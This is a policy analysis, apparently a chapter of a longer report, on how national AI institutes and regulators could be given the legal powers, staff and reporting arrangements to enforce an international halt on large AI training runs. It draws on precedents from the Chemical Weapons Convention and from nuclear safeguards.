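The Office can also enter buildings in a limited set of cases. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave the Office the power to carry out on-site inspections. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

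A government drafting a law for a halt treaty could copy much of this article. But the article applies only to certain AI systems, mainly products whose maker also built the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If the Office suspected that a company's chatbot broke the rules, it could visit the company's European premises. To investigate how the underlying model was trained, it has to rely mostly on documents and technical access under Articles 91 and 92. The right of entry also applies only within the EU, so the Office could not use it to inspect a data centre in Texas. And the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the EU would have to change the law before officials could pass inspection findings to a treaty's secretariat.

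The AI Act's sanctions have a similar limit, because the heaviest ones depend on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A developer could withdraw its model from the EU and keep training the next one in the United States, and a secret military project would have no European sales to lose.

The Office does receive one kind of information that a halt would need. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. However, this threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's limit, so a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would break the treaty without triggering the Act's presumption.

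Developers also calculate the figure themselves. The open letter that Uuk reports complains that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about computing power use. The letter is meant to make existing EU law work better, but a halt treaty would require very similar capacity.

Staff numbers also limit the Office. It had 145 people in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models because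 it has so few enforcers. Christoph cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

The Office can also call on outsiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. These part-time professors can help judge a difficult model, but they cannot guard a data centre.

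A rough calculation shows how quickly inspection uses up staff. Suppose a government keeps two inspectors at a large data centre around the clock. There are 168 hours in a week, and one person works about 35 of them, so each site needs about ten people:

2 × 168 ÷ 35 = 9.6

The Office's whole compliance team could cover three sites, and the UK institute's technical staff could cover about ten if they did no other work. Cameras and power meters would reduce the number of people needed on site, but somebody would still have to install them, check them for tampering and investigate alarms.

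### The three bodies compared

The table sets out how the UK, US and EU bodies stand on each of the six requirements.

| Requirement | UK AI Security Institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information | None; relies on cooperation | None; relies on agreements | Yes, since 2 August 2026, backed by fines |
| Models before release | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, under agreements with five developers | Can demand access for an evaluation; lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 |
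| Right to enter sites | None | None | Business premises in the EU, but only for certain AI systems |
| Knowledge of chips and their use | Research concentrates on models | Agreements concern models | Developers' own figures for large training runs |
| Staff and budget | Over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (June 2026); £120 million more announced in October | A unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department's budget | 145 staff, 34 of them in compliance (July 2026); 38 more proposed |
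| Handling of secrets | Some staff from the intelligence agencies and wider security community | Testing in classified environments (May 2026) | Confidentiality rules; few details in May on how it would secure a dangerous model |

The institutes' ability to keep secrets gets too little attention. The UK institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so the institute has senior people who know how to work with intelligence agencies. Secrecy is harder for the Commission because its officials come from 27 countries, whose national authorities vet them for access to classified material. When journalists asked in May how it would protect a powerful model from theft, its spokesperson promised precautions but gave no specifics. Under a halt treaty, an authority would also hold the location of every large group of chips in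 the country, which would be valuable to an enemy or a thief.

### The other seven countries

The Network's other national members started later or smaller, and several of their institutes are not separate agencies. The next table shows where each government first placed the work.

| Country | Arrangement at the start |
|---|---|
| Japan | An institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry (February 2024) |
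| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government designated as its institute (May 2024) |
| Canada | An institute in the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years (November 2024) |
| South Korea | An institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory (November 2024) |
| France | A partnership of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, with no new legal entity (early 2025) |
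| Australia | An institute in the federal industry department (announced November 2025) |
| Kenya | No separate institute when the Network began; the government took part directly |

A university centre or a public laboratory can test a model as well as a ministry can, and may find it easier to hire researchers, but it is poorly suited to searching a warehouse. France's looser arrangement could be more useful for a treaty than it looks, because the cybersecurity agency already belongs to the national security side of government. An institute's size matters less in these countries than in the United States, because a state with only two large data centres has less to monitor, although it also has to look for small groups of undeclared chips.

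### Why a model test cannot show that training has stopped

The institutes measure what a model can do, but a halt requires proof that nobody is carrying out a banned training run. More money and wider legal powers would help the institutes, but measuring what models can do would still not provide that proof.

Evaluators can only test a model that someone gives them. A government that breaks the treaty by training a model in secret will not hand it over, and testing the country's declared models, however carefully, will reveal nothing about the undeclared one. A halt therefore depends on whether the inspectors' list of chips is complete.

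Even a fairly good list may leave too much out. Imagine a country with a million H100s whose inspectors have found and are monitoring 99 per cent of them. The missing 10,000, at the same working rate as before, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 250,000 seconds

A 1 per cent error in the chip count could allow more than a hundred illegal training runs a year if somebody has gathered the missing chips in one place. The danger is much lower if the chips are scattered in small groups, so inspectors have to know how the missing chips are connected as well as how many there are.

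A model's abilities are also a poor guide to how much computation went into it. If methods keep improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model trained in 2029 with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP (10^25 divided by 27) would match one trained in 2026 with 10^25. Both would get the same score, even though the 2026 model used ten times the limit and the 2029 model was well under it. A halt on research should slow this improvement but would probably not stop it.

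An unexpectedly capable model would still be a good reason to investigate, but investigators would need the training code, chip records and electricity bills to find out what had happened.

In 2024 the UK institute said that its evaluations could not certify a model as safe. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions and tools in the time they allowed. Another team may get better results from the same model a month later. This is a bigger problem for a conditional pause treaty than for a halt treaty, which relies on test results less often.

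A company that invites an institute to test its model gets a free expert opinion and may learn about a dangerous flaw before its customers do, so it has a reason to cooperate and to hand over a version without safeguards. A company that is hiding a training run has no such reason. Inspectors have to assume that some declarations are false and some records are forged, which calls for the habits of a tax investigator or customs officer more than those of a research scientist. The institutes could hire such people, but they would then become quite different organisations.

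Some of the institutes' skills would carry over to verifying a halt. Machine learning engineers like those they employ are probably the people best able to check the code of permitted training runs or rerun declared computations. Most auditors of power stations or chemical plants would not know whether training code contained a forbidden method.

### Who knows about the chips

Most of the missing knowledge is in other parts of government. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced AI chips and checks that foreign buyers use them as they promised. The bureau and NIST are both part of the Commerce Department, so they could share information without a dispute between departments. America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025, recommended that Commerce and two White House offices explore chip features to verify a chip's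 location. The aim was to stop smuggling, but the same features would help treaty inspectors.

Export records do not cover domestic sales, however. A company that buys American-designed chips for a data centre in Virginia needs no export licence, so the bureau may know more about a shipment to Malaysia than about chips in nearby Virginia. To fill the register that the MIRI draft requires, it would need sales records from chip and server companies, and probably a new legal duty on owners to report. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit would have a similar gap. In the EU, national governments issue the export licences, so the AI Office would have to request records from all 27.

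Energy officials and electricity companies could find the large sites. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the cooling are included, so 10,000 of them need around 14 megawatts, and nobody connects a load of that size without talking to the grid operator. The smallest group of chips that must be declared under the MIRI draft, just over 16 H100s, needs about 22 kilowatts, less than half of what a typical rapid charger for electric cars can draw, so electricity data would be almost useless for finding groups this small. The US Department of Energy has the further advantage that its laboratories operate some of the world's largest supercomputers and its staff have long experience of guarding nuclear material.

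To find hidden sites, governments would turn to the intelligence agencies, which have satellites, intercepted messages and human sources. They are the only bodies here whose normal work includes finding out what a foreign government has left out of its declarations. But they dislike revealing how they know things, so an authority might receive a warning that it could not repeat to a judge or a foreign inspector.

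Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the UK's 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Its staff will presumably learn to seize logs, trace what a system did and deal with companies after an incident. This is closer to treaty enforcement than most of the AI Security Institute's research, but the unit will examine the behaviour of existing AI systems, not the hardware used to train new ones.

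Investigating a suspected illegal training run would require several of these offices to work together. The grid operator might notice a warehouse drawing 14 megawatts, and export control or customs officers might match the chips' serial numbers to a company that reported them broken. Police or inspectors with a warrant would have to enter the building. Someone would then have to examine the code on the machines to determine whether it is training a forbidden model or doing permitted work such as weather forecasting, and the institute's engineers are the most likely to know.

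## Giving a national body the legal power to enforce a halt

Police cannot get a warrant to search for a training run until a law makes that run illegal. Every country that joined a halt treaty would have to turn it into domestic law and give its AI institute or another office the power to enforce it. The most useful model is the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. It bans a whole class of weapons and also regulates private companies, because some of the chemicals used in weapons are also used to make plastics, dyes and pesticides. A halt treaty would have the same difficulty with chips, since those that could train a banned model also run legal ones.

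### Article VII and its record

Article VII of the convention requires each member state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. The penalties must also apply to the state's citizens abroad. Each state must name or set up a National Authority as its point of contact with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. It must also tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted. OPCW (2019) treats these duties as a baseline and says that national implementation requires much more work.

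Governments have specified the day-to-day duties of a National Authority. India's list, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, includes collecting data, making declarations and checking their accuracy, negotiating agreements for individual facilities, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information. The same duties would suit a body enforcing a halt fairly well if they covered chips instead of chemicals.

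The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of 193 members had named an authority by the end of July 2025, with Somalia the only exception. But only 130 had adopted all the basic legal measures, 28 years after the treaty came into force. The table shows how many states reported each measure in 2013, when the OPCW began using its current criteria, and in 2025.

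| Measure | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covering all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| No law, or none reported | 47 | 27 |
| Criminal law that fully covers citizens abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Full powers to get inspectors into facilities | 95 | 118 |
| Full protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

Progress is slow. OPCW (2021) reported 118 states with full legislation, and 12 more reached that point in the following four years. At three a year, the remaining 63 would need another 21 years. The figures also rest on governments' own reports, and only 9 of the 27 states without a law answered the OPCW's latest request for an update. Even a state with full legislation may not enforce it.

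The reasons for delay are mostly mundane. According to the OPCW, some governments have more pressing business, and others have to explain the subject to new ministers after an election. Ministries disagree or don't know what the others are doing, staff leave without passing on what they know, and a few countries have nobody who can draft the law. Almost all the states without a law have a draft, but some drafts have been stuck for years. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have given up on theirs and plan to start again.

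The OPCW helps with most of this. In the year to July 2025, its staff commented on legal texts from six states, held two sessions of a forum where officials look for gaps in their own laws, and arranged five new partnerships between experienced National Authorities and less experienced ones. They also brought in four senior decision-makers to learn why their country should pass its bill. This help is cheap and probably worth copying, but it takes years to work.

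Gaps in national law do limited damage to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because many of the states without the required laws have little chemical industry. Chips are easier to move than a chemical plant. At the MIRI draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and a developer could ship them to a country with spare electricity and no law against training. A halt treaty would therefore need a much larger share of its members to pass the required laws than the convention has achieved.

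### From naming an office to notifying the treaty body

A government can usually name its national authority with a letter or an executive order. The MIRI draft requires a domestic agency only for the control of research, so it has no equivalent of the National Authority that Article VII requires. Negotiators should probably add one. Otherwise the technical secretariat might receive a chip register from one ministry and a notice of a training run from another, and get no answer from either when the two disagree.

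The criminal law is harder to write. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no prosecutor could prove that an unfinished model would have become one. Their draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A domestic law could leave out intent and make it a crime to train above 10^24 FLOP without permission. It would also have to copy the treaty's rule for counting operations, which uses the total number or its equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Otherwise, a defendant who had used 8-bit arithmetic could dispute the total.

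Legislators would have to decide how much a person must have known to be guilty. A company director who orders a banned training run is an easy case. A cloud company is harder, because its managers may in good faith have rented chips to twenty accounts without noticing that one customer controlled them all. Prison for the director and a heavy fine for the careless cloud company seem about right. In Britain, making or using a chemical weapon carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so severe penalties for the worst cases would have a precedent.

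The limits will also change, and domestic laws may not keep up. The OPCW's members added new substances to the convention's most tightly controlled list of chemicals, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the new list applied in the domestic law of only 82 states. Some states copy the list into an act of parliament, some put it in regulations or a national control list, and others refer to the treaty's own list, so their law can change with it. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general of the Technical Body could lower a training limit overnight. A state that had written 10^24 into an act of parliament would then be in breach until its legislature amended the act.

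A law that refers to the treaty's current limits solves this problem but creates a constitutional one, because foreign officials would in effect be rewriting a criminal law. In 2006, a US appeals court considered decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States ratified it. The court held that those decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress could instead give a domestic agency the power to adopt new limits by emergency regulation. The agency would need to act within hours, and a court could still review whether it had stayed within its powers.

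Licensing covers what remains legal, including training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the ownership of covered chip clusters. The government can make consent to inspections a condition of a licence, which is particularly useful in the United States. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it, but the majority treated inspections required in return for a permit differently. Inspectors who live beside a data centre for years are more intrusive than a yearly visit, but a licence would put the government in a stronger position to defend their access against a similar claim.

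Rights of entry need the most care where inspectors suspect a hidden site. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required officials to get a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection of a declared facility, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to suspect a violation. The MIRI draft gives the host country 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection. American officials could perhaps find a judge in that time, but they might not have evidence they could show the judge. Under the EU's new power to inspect companies, a national judge may not question whether an inspection is necessary. That power would be difficult to copy in American law.

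Congress also gave the president the power to refuse a chemical inspection that might threaten national security. An American law on a halt would very likely contain a similar clause, and China would notice it.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could seize chips under the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. At about $31,000 a chip, compensation for a million H100s would be $31 billion. The draft avoids most of this expense by leaving the chips with their owners. The law would still need to let the government seize chips from people who hide them, and to include a rule for chips that the treaty forces someone to switch off.

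The authority then needs money and people. Suppose a country has 500 sites to check within 120 days, and that three inspectors spend two days at each. The 120 days contain about 85 working days:

500 × 3 × 2 ÷ 85 = about 35 inspectors

A government could borrow 35 people from its customs service and nuclear regulator for four months, but it would have to hire the much larger permanent staff that would guard the big data centres and search for undeclared chips. Some of these people would need security clearances, which often take months. The government would have to hire the staff before the treaty came into force, so its parliament would have to approve the money before anybody knew whether the treaty would take effect.

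Notifying the treaty organisation is the last step and the easiest to do once, but the authority then has to keep reporting. Under the chemical convention, Britain makes three main declarations a year. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes one on the past year's activities, due within 90 days of the year's end, and two on the coming year's plans, due 60 or 90 days before it begins. Industry, universities and government bodies supply the figures. Under the MIRI draft, a chip authority would report much more often. The law must therefore require operators to send their figures to the authority before each of its reporting deadlines, and set a penalty for sending them late.

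### How long it took in America and Britain

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force. The treaty gave members 30 days to declare their relevant chemical plants. Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the president formally assigned the main roles in June 1999. The State Department became the National Authority and deals with the OPCW, the treaty's international body. The Commerce Department, which already regulated exports, collects declarations from companies and accompanies inspectors to their sites. It published its regulations at the end of December 1999, and international inspectors began visiting American chemical companies in May 2000, three years after ratification.

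Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act and the Commerce Department's regulations as evidence that a government can make private industry comply with a treaty. But the United States missed a 30-day deadline by almost three years, despite its wealth, legal expertise and established chemical industry. Britain took the better approach of legislating first. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the treaty the following month.

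Britain's departure from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a closer test of how quickly a country can build an inspection system. Euratom's inspectors used to check that nobody diverted civil nuclear material in Britain. These checks are known as safeguards. After confirming in January 2017 that Britain would leave, the government chose the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to take them over. ONR already regulated nuclear safety and security and had a small safeguards team, but it had to recruit and train inspectors and nuclear material accountants, and build a computer system that could report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

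In autumn 2017, ONR told MPs that it would not match Euratom's standards by March 2019, when Britain then expected to leave, and would aim first for the minimum that the country's international obligations required. The delays to Brexit gave it more time. The table compares the main dates with the MIRI draft's deadline, assuming a halt treaty comes into force on 1 January 2028 and the government starts work that day.

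| Event | Actual date for UK safeguards | Days from the start | Equivalent date under the halt treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government confirms the decision | 26 January 2017 | 0 | 1 January 2028 |
| **Chip register due under the MIRI draft** | | **120** | **30 April 2028** |
| Bill reaches Parliament | 11 October 2017 | 258 | 15 September 2028 |
| Bill becomes law | 26 June 2018 | 516 | 31 May 2029 |
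| First planned date for leaving Euratom | 29 March 2019 | 792 | 3 March 2030 |
| ONR takes over | 31 December 2020 | 1,435 | 6 December 2031 |

At this pace, the government would not yet have a bill before Parliament when the register fell due. ONR's task was easier in most respects, since ONR already existed, British nuclear operators already kept the records that Euratom required, and everybody knew where the reactors were. But Brexit set the timetable, and ONR had no reason to start before Euratom's inspectors stopped work. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would hurry, as Parliament did in March 2020 when it passed the Coronavirus Act, a very long law, in under a week.

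An emergency act could make large training runs illegal in a few days, and the companies that own the biggest data centres would probably obey it. Finding the small clusters for the register would take longer. In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues consider staged deadlines, which would give states 10 days to bring sites with more than 100,000 H100s under control and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. They note that a slower schedule also gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Even so, staged deadlines seem better than a single one that most members would miss, because if most states were late, it would be harder to tell which were late on purpose.

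The safest course is to do most of the work before the treaty comes into force. Members could agree to ratify only when their laws and offices are ready, as Britain did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an announced gap of a year or two could encourage developers to finish as many large training runs as possible before the ban. To prevent this, governments could temporarily freeze runs above the limit under an emergency law that expires unless the treaty comes into force.

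### One authority or several

Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* sets out the simplest arrangement, a single authority for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons with its own director and staff. The United States divides the work between departments, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a joint meeting of ministries, with further bodies at the local level.

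A single office is easier to hold responsible. If a shipment of chips disappears between the port and the data centre, the office can't claim that another department was tracking it. Poor coordination is also one of the most common faults the OPCW finds. Some National Authorities don't know all of their own country's laws because other ministries haven't told them about changes.

On the other hand, the knowledge needed to enforce a halt is already spread across government. Moving it into one agency would take years, and intelligence agencies would refuse to hand over their sources. A single authority is also easier for an industry or a hostile minister to capture. Two offices that receive the same figures can catch each other's mistakes.

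The American arrangement suggests a compromise where one office answers to the treaty organisation and others do defined parts of the work. For a halt, the law should also require those offices to share chip records, electricity data and the results of searches within a fixed time. Voluntary cooperation between departments may be enough for yearly declarations, but a large hidden cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within days.

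### The institute or a regulator that it advises

The main argument for giving the powers to an institute itself is speed. Its staff know the models, the companies and each other. If another office made the decisions, it would have to ask the institute about every unfamiliar piece of training code and might misunderstand the answer. Regulators that depend on outside advice can also lose the ability to judge it. This argument is strong under a conditional pause treaty, where having someone other than the evaluators decide would mostly add delay.

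Under a halt treaty, most decisions would concern chips, records and buildings. An existing regulator already has an appeals process and staff who can write notices that withstand legal challenge, preserve evidence and deal with owners who refuse entry. An institute would have to build all of this, and its researchers might leave if they had to prepare witness statements. Even ONR, an established regulator with a legal department and an inspectorate, needed almost four years to take on a related task.

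A regulator that takes technical advice from the institute therefore looks like the better design for a halt, at least in large countries. The law would have to make that advice effective, for example by requiring the regulator to consult the institute before approving a training run, to answer within a few days if the institute warns of a violation, and to record its reasons when it disagrees. The institute's engineers could also join inspections as officers of the regulator, with a right to enter for that visit only.

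The main risk in this arrangement is that the institute will be a weak adviser. Ministers could ignore it because it has no powers, or cut its budget once the regulator has hired a few engineers. Protecting the institute's budget and giving it the right to publish, with secret details removed, would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

### Promoting AI and policing it

Governments often ask the department that promotes an industry to regulate it too. The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic example of how this can go wrong. From 1954, the law required the commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Critics argued for years that the commission was too lenient about radiation, reactor siting and emergency cooling systems, because strict rules would have slowed the industry it wanted to build. By 1974 it had lost so much support that Congress abolished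 it. In January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate energy agency took over research and development.

The combined commission employed the country's best nuclear scientists and owned the laboratories, and a regulator without that expertise might have banned safe designs or approved dangerous ones. When Congress split the commission, the regulatory staff took their expertise to the new body. Congress waited twenty years to make the split because the combined arrangement was convenient for nearly everybody involved, and a halt treaty might not survive twenty years of lenient enforcement.

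Some organisations still do both jobs. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, raises the possibility that AI needs an institution with a dual mandate like the IAEA's. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. The help gives poorer states a reason to accept the inspections, and a halt treaty could offer access to permitted AI for the same purpose. However, the IAEA mostly supervises governments and does not depend on one national industry for its political support.

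The US center would have the most obvious conflict of interest, because its mandate includes defending American AI companies against foreign regulation. No foreign inspector would trust its register of chips under that mandate, so Congress would have to remove that part before giving the center enforcement powers. The UK institute's research mandate is a better fit, but the institute sits in a department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, is a separate public corporation, and a UK chip authority should probably have similar independence. Ministers would still decide whether Britain stays in the treaty, but they could no longer decide whether a particular company had broken it.

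### Whether enforcement would end voluntary access

An institute's staff are most likely to object that companies would stop talking to them. At present, a bad test result leads at worst to an embarrassing conversation. If the institute could also prosecute, developers would bring lawyers to every meeting, engineers would stop volunteering doubts, and the institute would receive only the information the law required. It might then know less than it does now, despite having more power.

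Aviation provides good evidence that this happens. In the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant because the agency could also suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. It removes names before it shares what it has learned, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in a very large number of reports.

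The objection is weaker for a halt than for ordinary regulation. Voluntary access is valuable now because companies keep producing stronger models that outsiders need to understand before release, and a halt would stop most of that production. The authority would need serial numbers, power readings and training code, and relying on companies to volunteer any of these would be foolish.

The loss would be greatest in the months before the treaty came into force. Governments would then want frank answers about how capable existing models were, and the companies would know that those answers might help to close part of their business. Throughout the halt, engineers would also be important sources of information about accidental discoveries and colleagues who were acting suspiciously. For both reasons, it makes sense to copy the aviation arrangement and let people report problems to the institute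 without speaking to a prosecutor. The promise of confidentiality would need an exception for deliberate violations, and the law would have to define that exception narrowly enough for an engineer to understand it before calling.

This strengthens the case for a separate regulator. A government that still gives the powers to its institute could separate the evaluators and their files from the investigators and theirs, and let evaluators pass on information only in listed circumstances. Companies would be right to doubt this barrier if the same director ran both groups.

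### What a statute for an institute would change

An institute has a statutory footing when an act of parliament or Congress sets out its purpose. This makes the institute harder to abolish or redirect, which matters after the renamings of 2025 and 2026, but it does not necessarily give the institute power over companies.

In November 2024, the British minister Peter Kyle said that the government would legislate to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the UK's AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. The first change would guarantee access to new models, and the second would give the institute some independence from ministers. Neither would allow anyone to stop a training run or search a data centre.

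The American proposals of the same year were more modest. A Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, and a House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would each have given the US institute's work a legal basis while keeping it focused on research, standards and voluntary testing. Committees approved both bills, but Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing either. Either law would have done more to protect the institute from a hostile commerce secretary than to prepare it to enforce a treaty.

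South Korea went further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act provides for an AI safety research institute that assesses risks, develops evaluation methods and cooperates with other countries. It also imposes safety duties on developers of very large models. The government set the threshold for these models at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. The science ministry, not the institute, investigates companies and can order them to correct violations. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

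South Korea has already chosen to pair a regulator with a technical institute. To join a halt treaty, it could lower the threshold, turn the safety duties into a ban, raise the penalties enormously and extend the ministry's powers to cover companies' chips as well as their paperwork. These changes would require a lot of legislation, but the country already has an office whose investigators have legal authority over AI developers.

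### States without an institute

Most countries have no AI institute, and most of those countries don't need one for a halt. A country with no covered chip clusters could pass a short law that forbids anyone to own or assemble one, tell customs officers to look for large shipments of AI chips, and name an existing office as its contact. It could then submit an empty register. The law should also cover the country's citizens abroad, as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons, so that an engineer could not escape prosecution by moving to a country without such a law.

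A country with an AI institute does not necessarily have good laws for implementing treaties either. Eight of the nine countries in the Network have chemical weapons laws that cover all the basic measures. The OPCW lists the ninth, Kenya, among states that have either not adopted such a law or not reported one, though Kenya has a draft.

An office that already handles dangerous technology could enforce the halt. Botswana's authority began with chemical weapons, and parliament later extended its responsibilities to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Adding AI chips to the responsibilities of such a body would be a much smaller step than founding a new one. Its officers would still need training, since experience with chemical weapons may not have taught them to recognise AI hardware such as a rack of H100s.

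Small states could also share a regulator. Six countries in the eastern Caribbean have a joint civil aviation authority, so none of them has to hire a full set of inspectors for a few airlines and airports. A regional chip authority could keep the registers, employ two or three engineers and send them wherever a member needed help. Euratom does something similar on a far larger scale, with one inspectorate for the civil nuclear material of all its members. Each country would still need its own law, because a court in Saint Lucia, for example, could not issue a warrant or send anyone to prison without a Saint Lucian statute.

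Sharing also has political risks. Members might protect one another, or the largest might dominate the staff. If one government stopped paying, inspections could lapse in every member country. The treaty organisation could reduce these risks by paying part of the cost and drafting a model law for each parliament to adapt. The OPCW already supports joint work of this kind. It has signed an agreement with the Community of Portuguese-Speaking Countries, six of whose members are in Africa, to help them advance their chemical weapons laws.

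## How a national authority would report to international inspectors and be checked by them

A national authority under a halt treaty would tell international inspectors what its country's companies, universities and armed forces were doing with their chips, even though its own government paid its staff and could replace its director. The records it had already collected would save inspectors a lot of work, but a dishonest authority could arrange them to hide violations. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. They use each state's figures but take enough measurements themselves to have a good chance of catching a false one.

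### How nuclear inspectors use a state's accounts

Most countries without nuclear weapons have an agreement with the IAEA that follows a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 of the model requires each country to run a state system of accounting and control, which records the country's nuclear material and reports on it. The paragraph also requires the IAEA to verify the system's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations", and to take account of how well the system works.

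The accounts resemble a shop's stocktaking. For each part of a nuclear site, the operator records what arrives and what leaves, and periodically compares the books with what is actually there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, check seals, and weigh or sample some of the material. Cameras and sensors monitor the sites between visits. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

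Records of nuclear material rarely match the measured stock exactly, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. In January 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years of operation, about 3 per cent of what it should have separated. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Japan later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, and there is no sign that anybody stole or diverted the rest. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted exactly, so a gap in a chip register is either a clerical mistake or a missing chip.

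North Korea's case shows why inspectors need their own measurements. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples at the site, and the analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite pictures then pointed to two undeclared waste stores. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea refused. An inspectorate that only checked North Korea's records for consistency might well have found nothing. Under a halt treaty, inspectors would get evidence comparable to those samples from their own power meters, or by rerunning computations on their own machines.

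The IAEA also had to learn to look beyond declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. In response, the 1997 Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places where a country has declared no nuclear material and, as Scher and colleagues note, interview the people who work there.

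The 1972 model also gives countries a reason to run a good national system. When the IAEA decides how often to inspect, it can consider how promptly the state reports and how independent its accounting system is of the operators. A halt treaty should copy this, though some institutes would have trouble showing that they are independent. The UK institute, for example, has priority access to public supercomputers, so if it kept the national register it would be certifying machines that its own researchers use.

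### Euratom, ABACC and the price of checking twice

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had its own inspectors before the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the treaty negotiations in the 1960s, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons wanted to keep these inspectors and saw little need for a second set. The Soviet Union objected that West Germany's allies would in effect be inspecting one another. The final treaty let countries make their agreements with the IAEA as a group, but the IAEA kept the right to verify. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries waited to ratify the treaty until 1975, after Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on terms, and that agreement took effect in 1977.

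Operators then had two groups of inspectors checking the same material. The agreement allowed IAEA staff to do some of their work by observing Euratom's inspectors, but the arrangement remained expensive and the two groups still duplicated much of each other's work. In 1992 the two organisations adopted a "New Partnership Approach", under which they shared equipment and tried not to send two people to do one person's job, though each still had to reach its own conclusion.

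Brazil and Argentina had each pursued nuclear programmes that worried the other. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. In a further agreement that year, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA added international verification.

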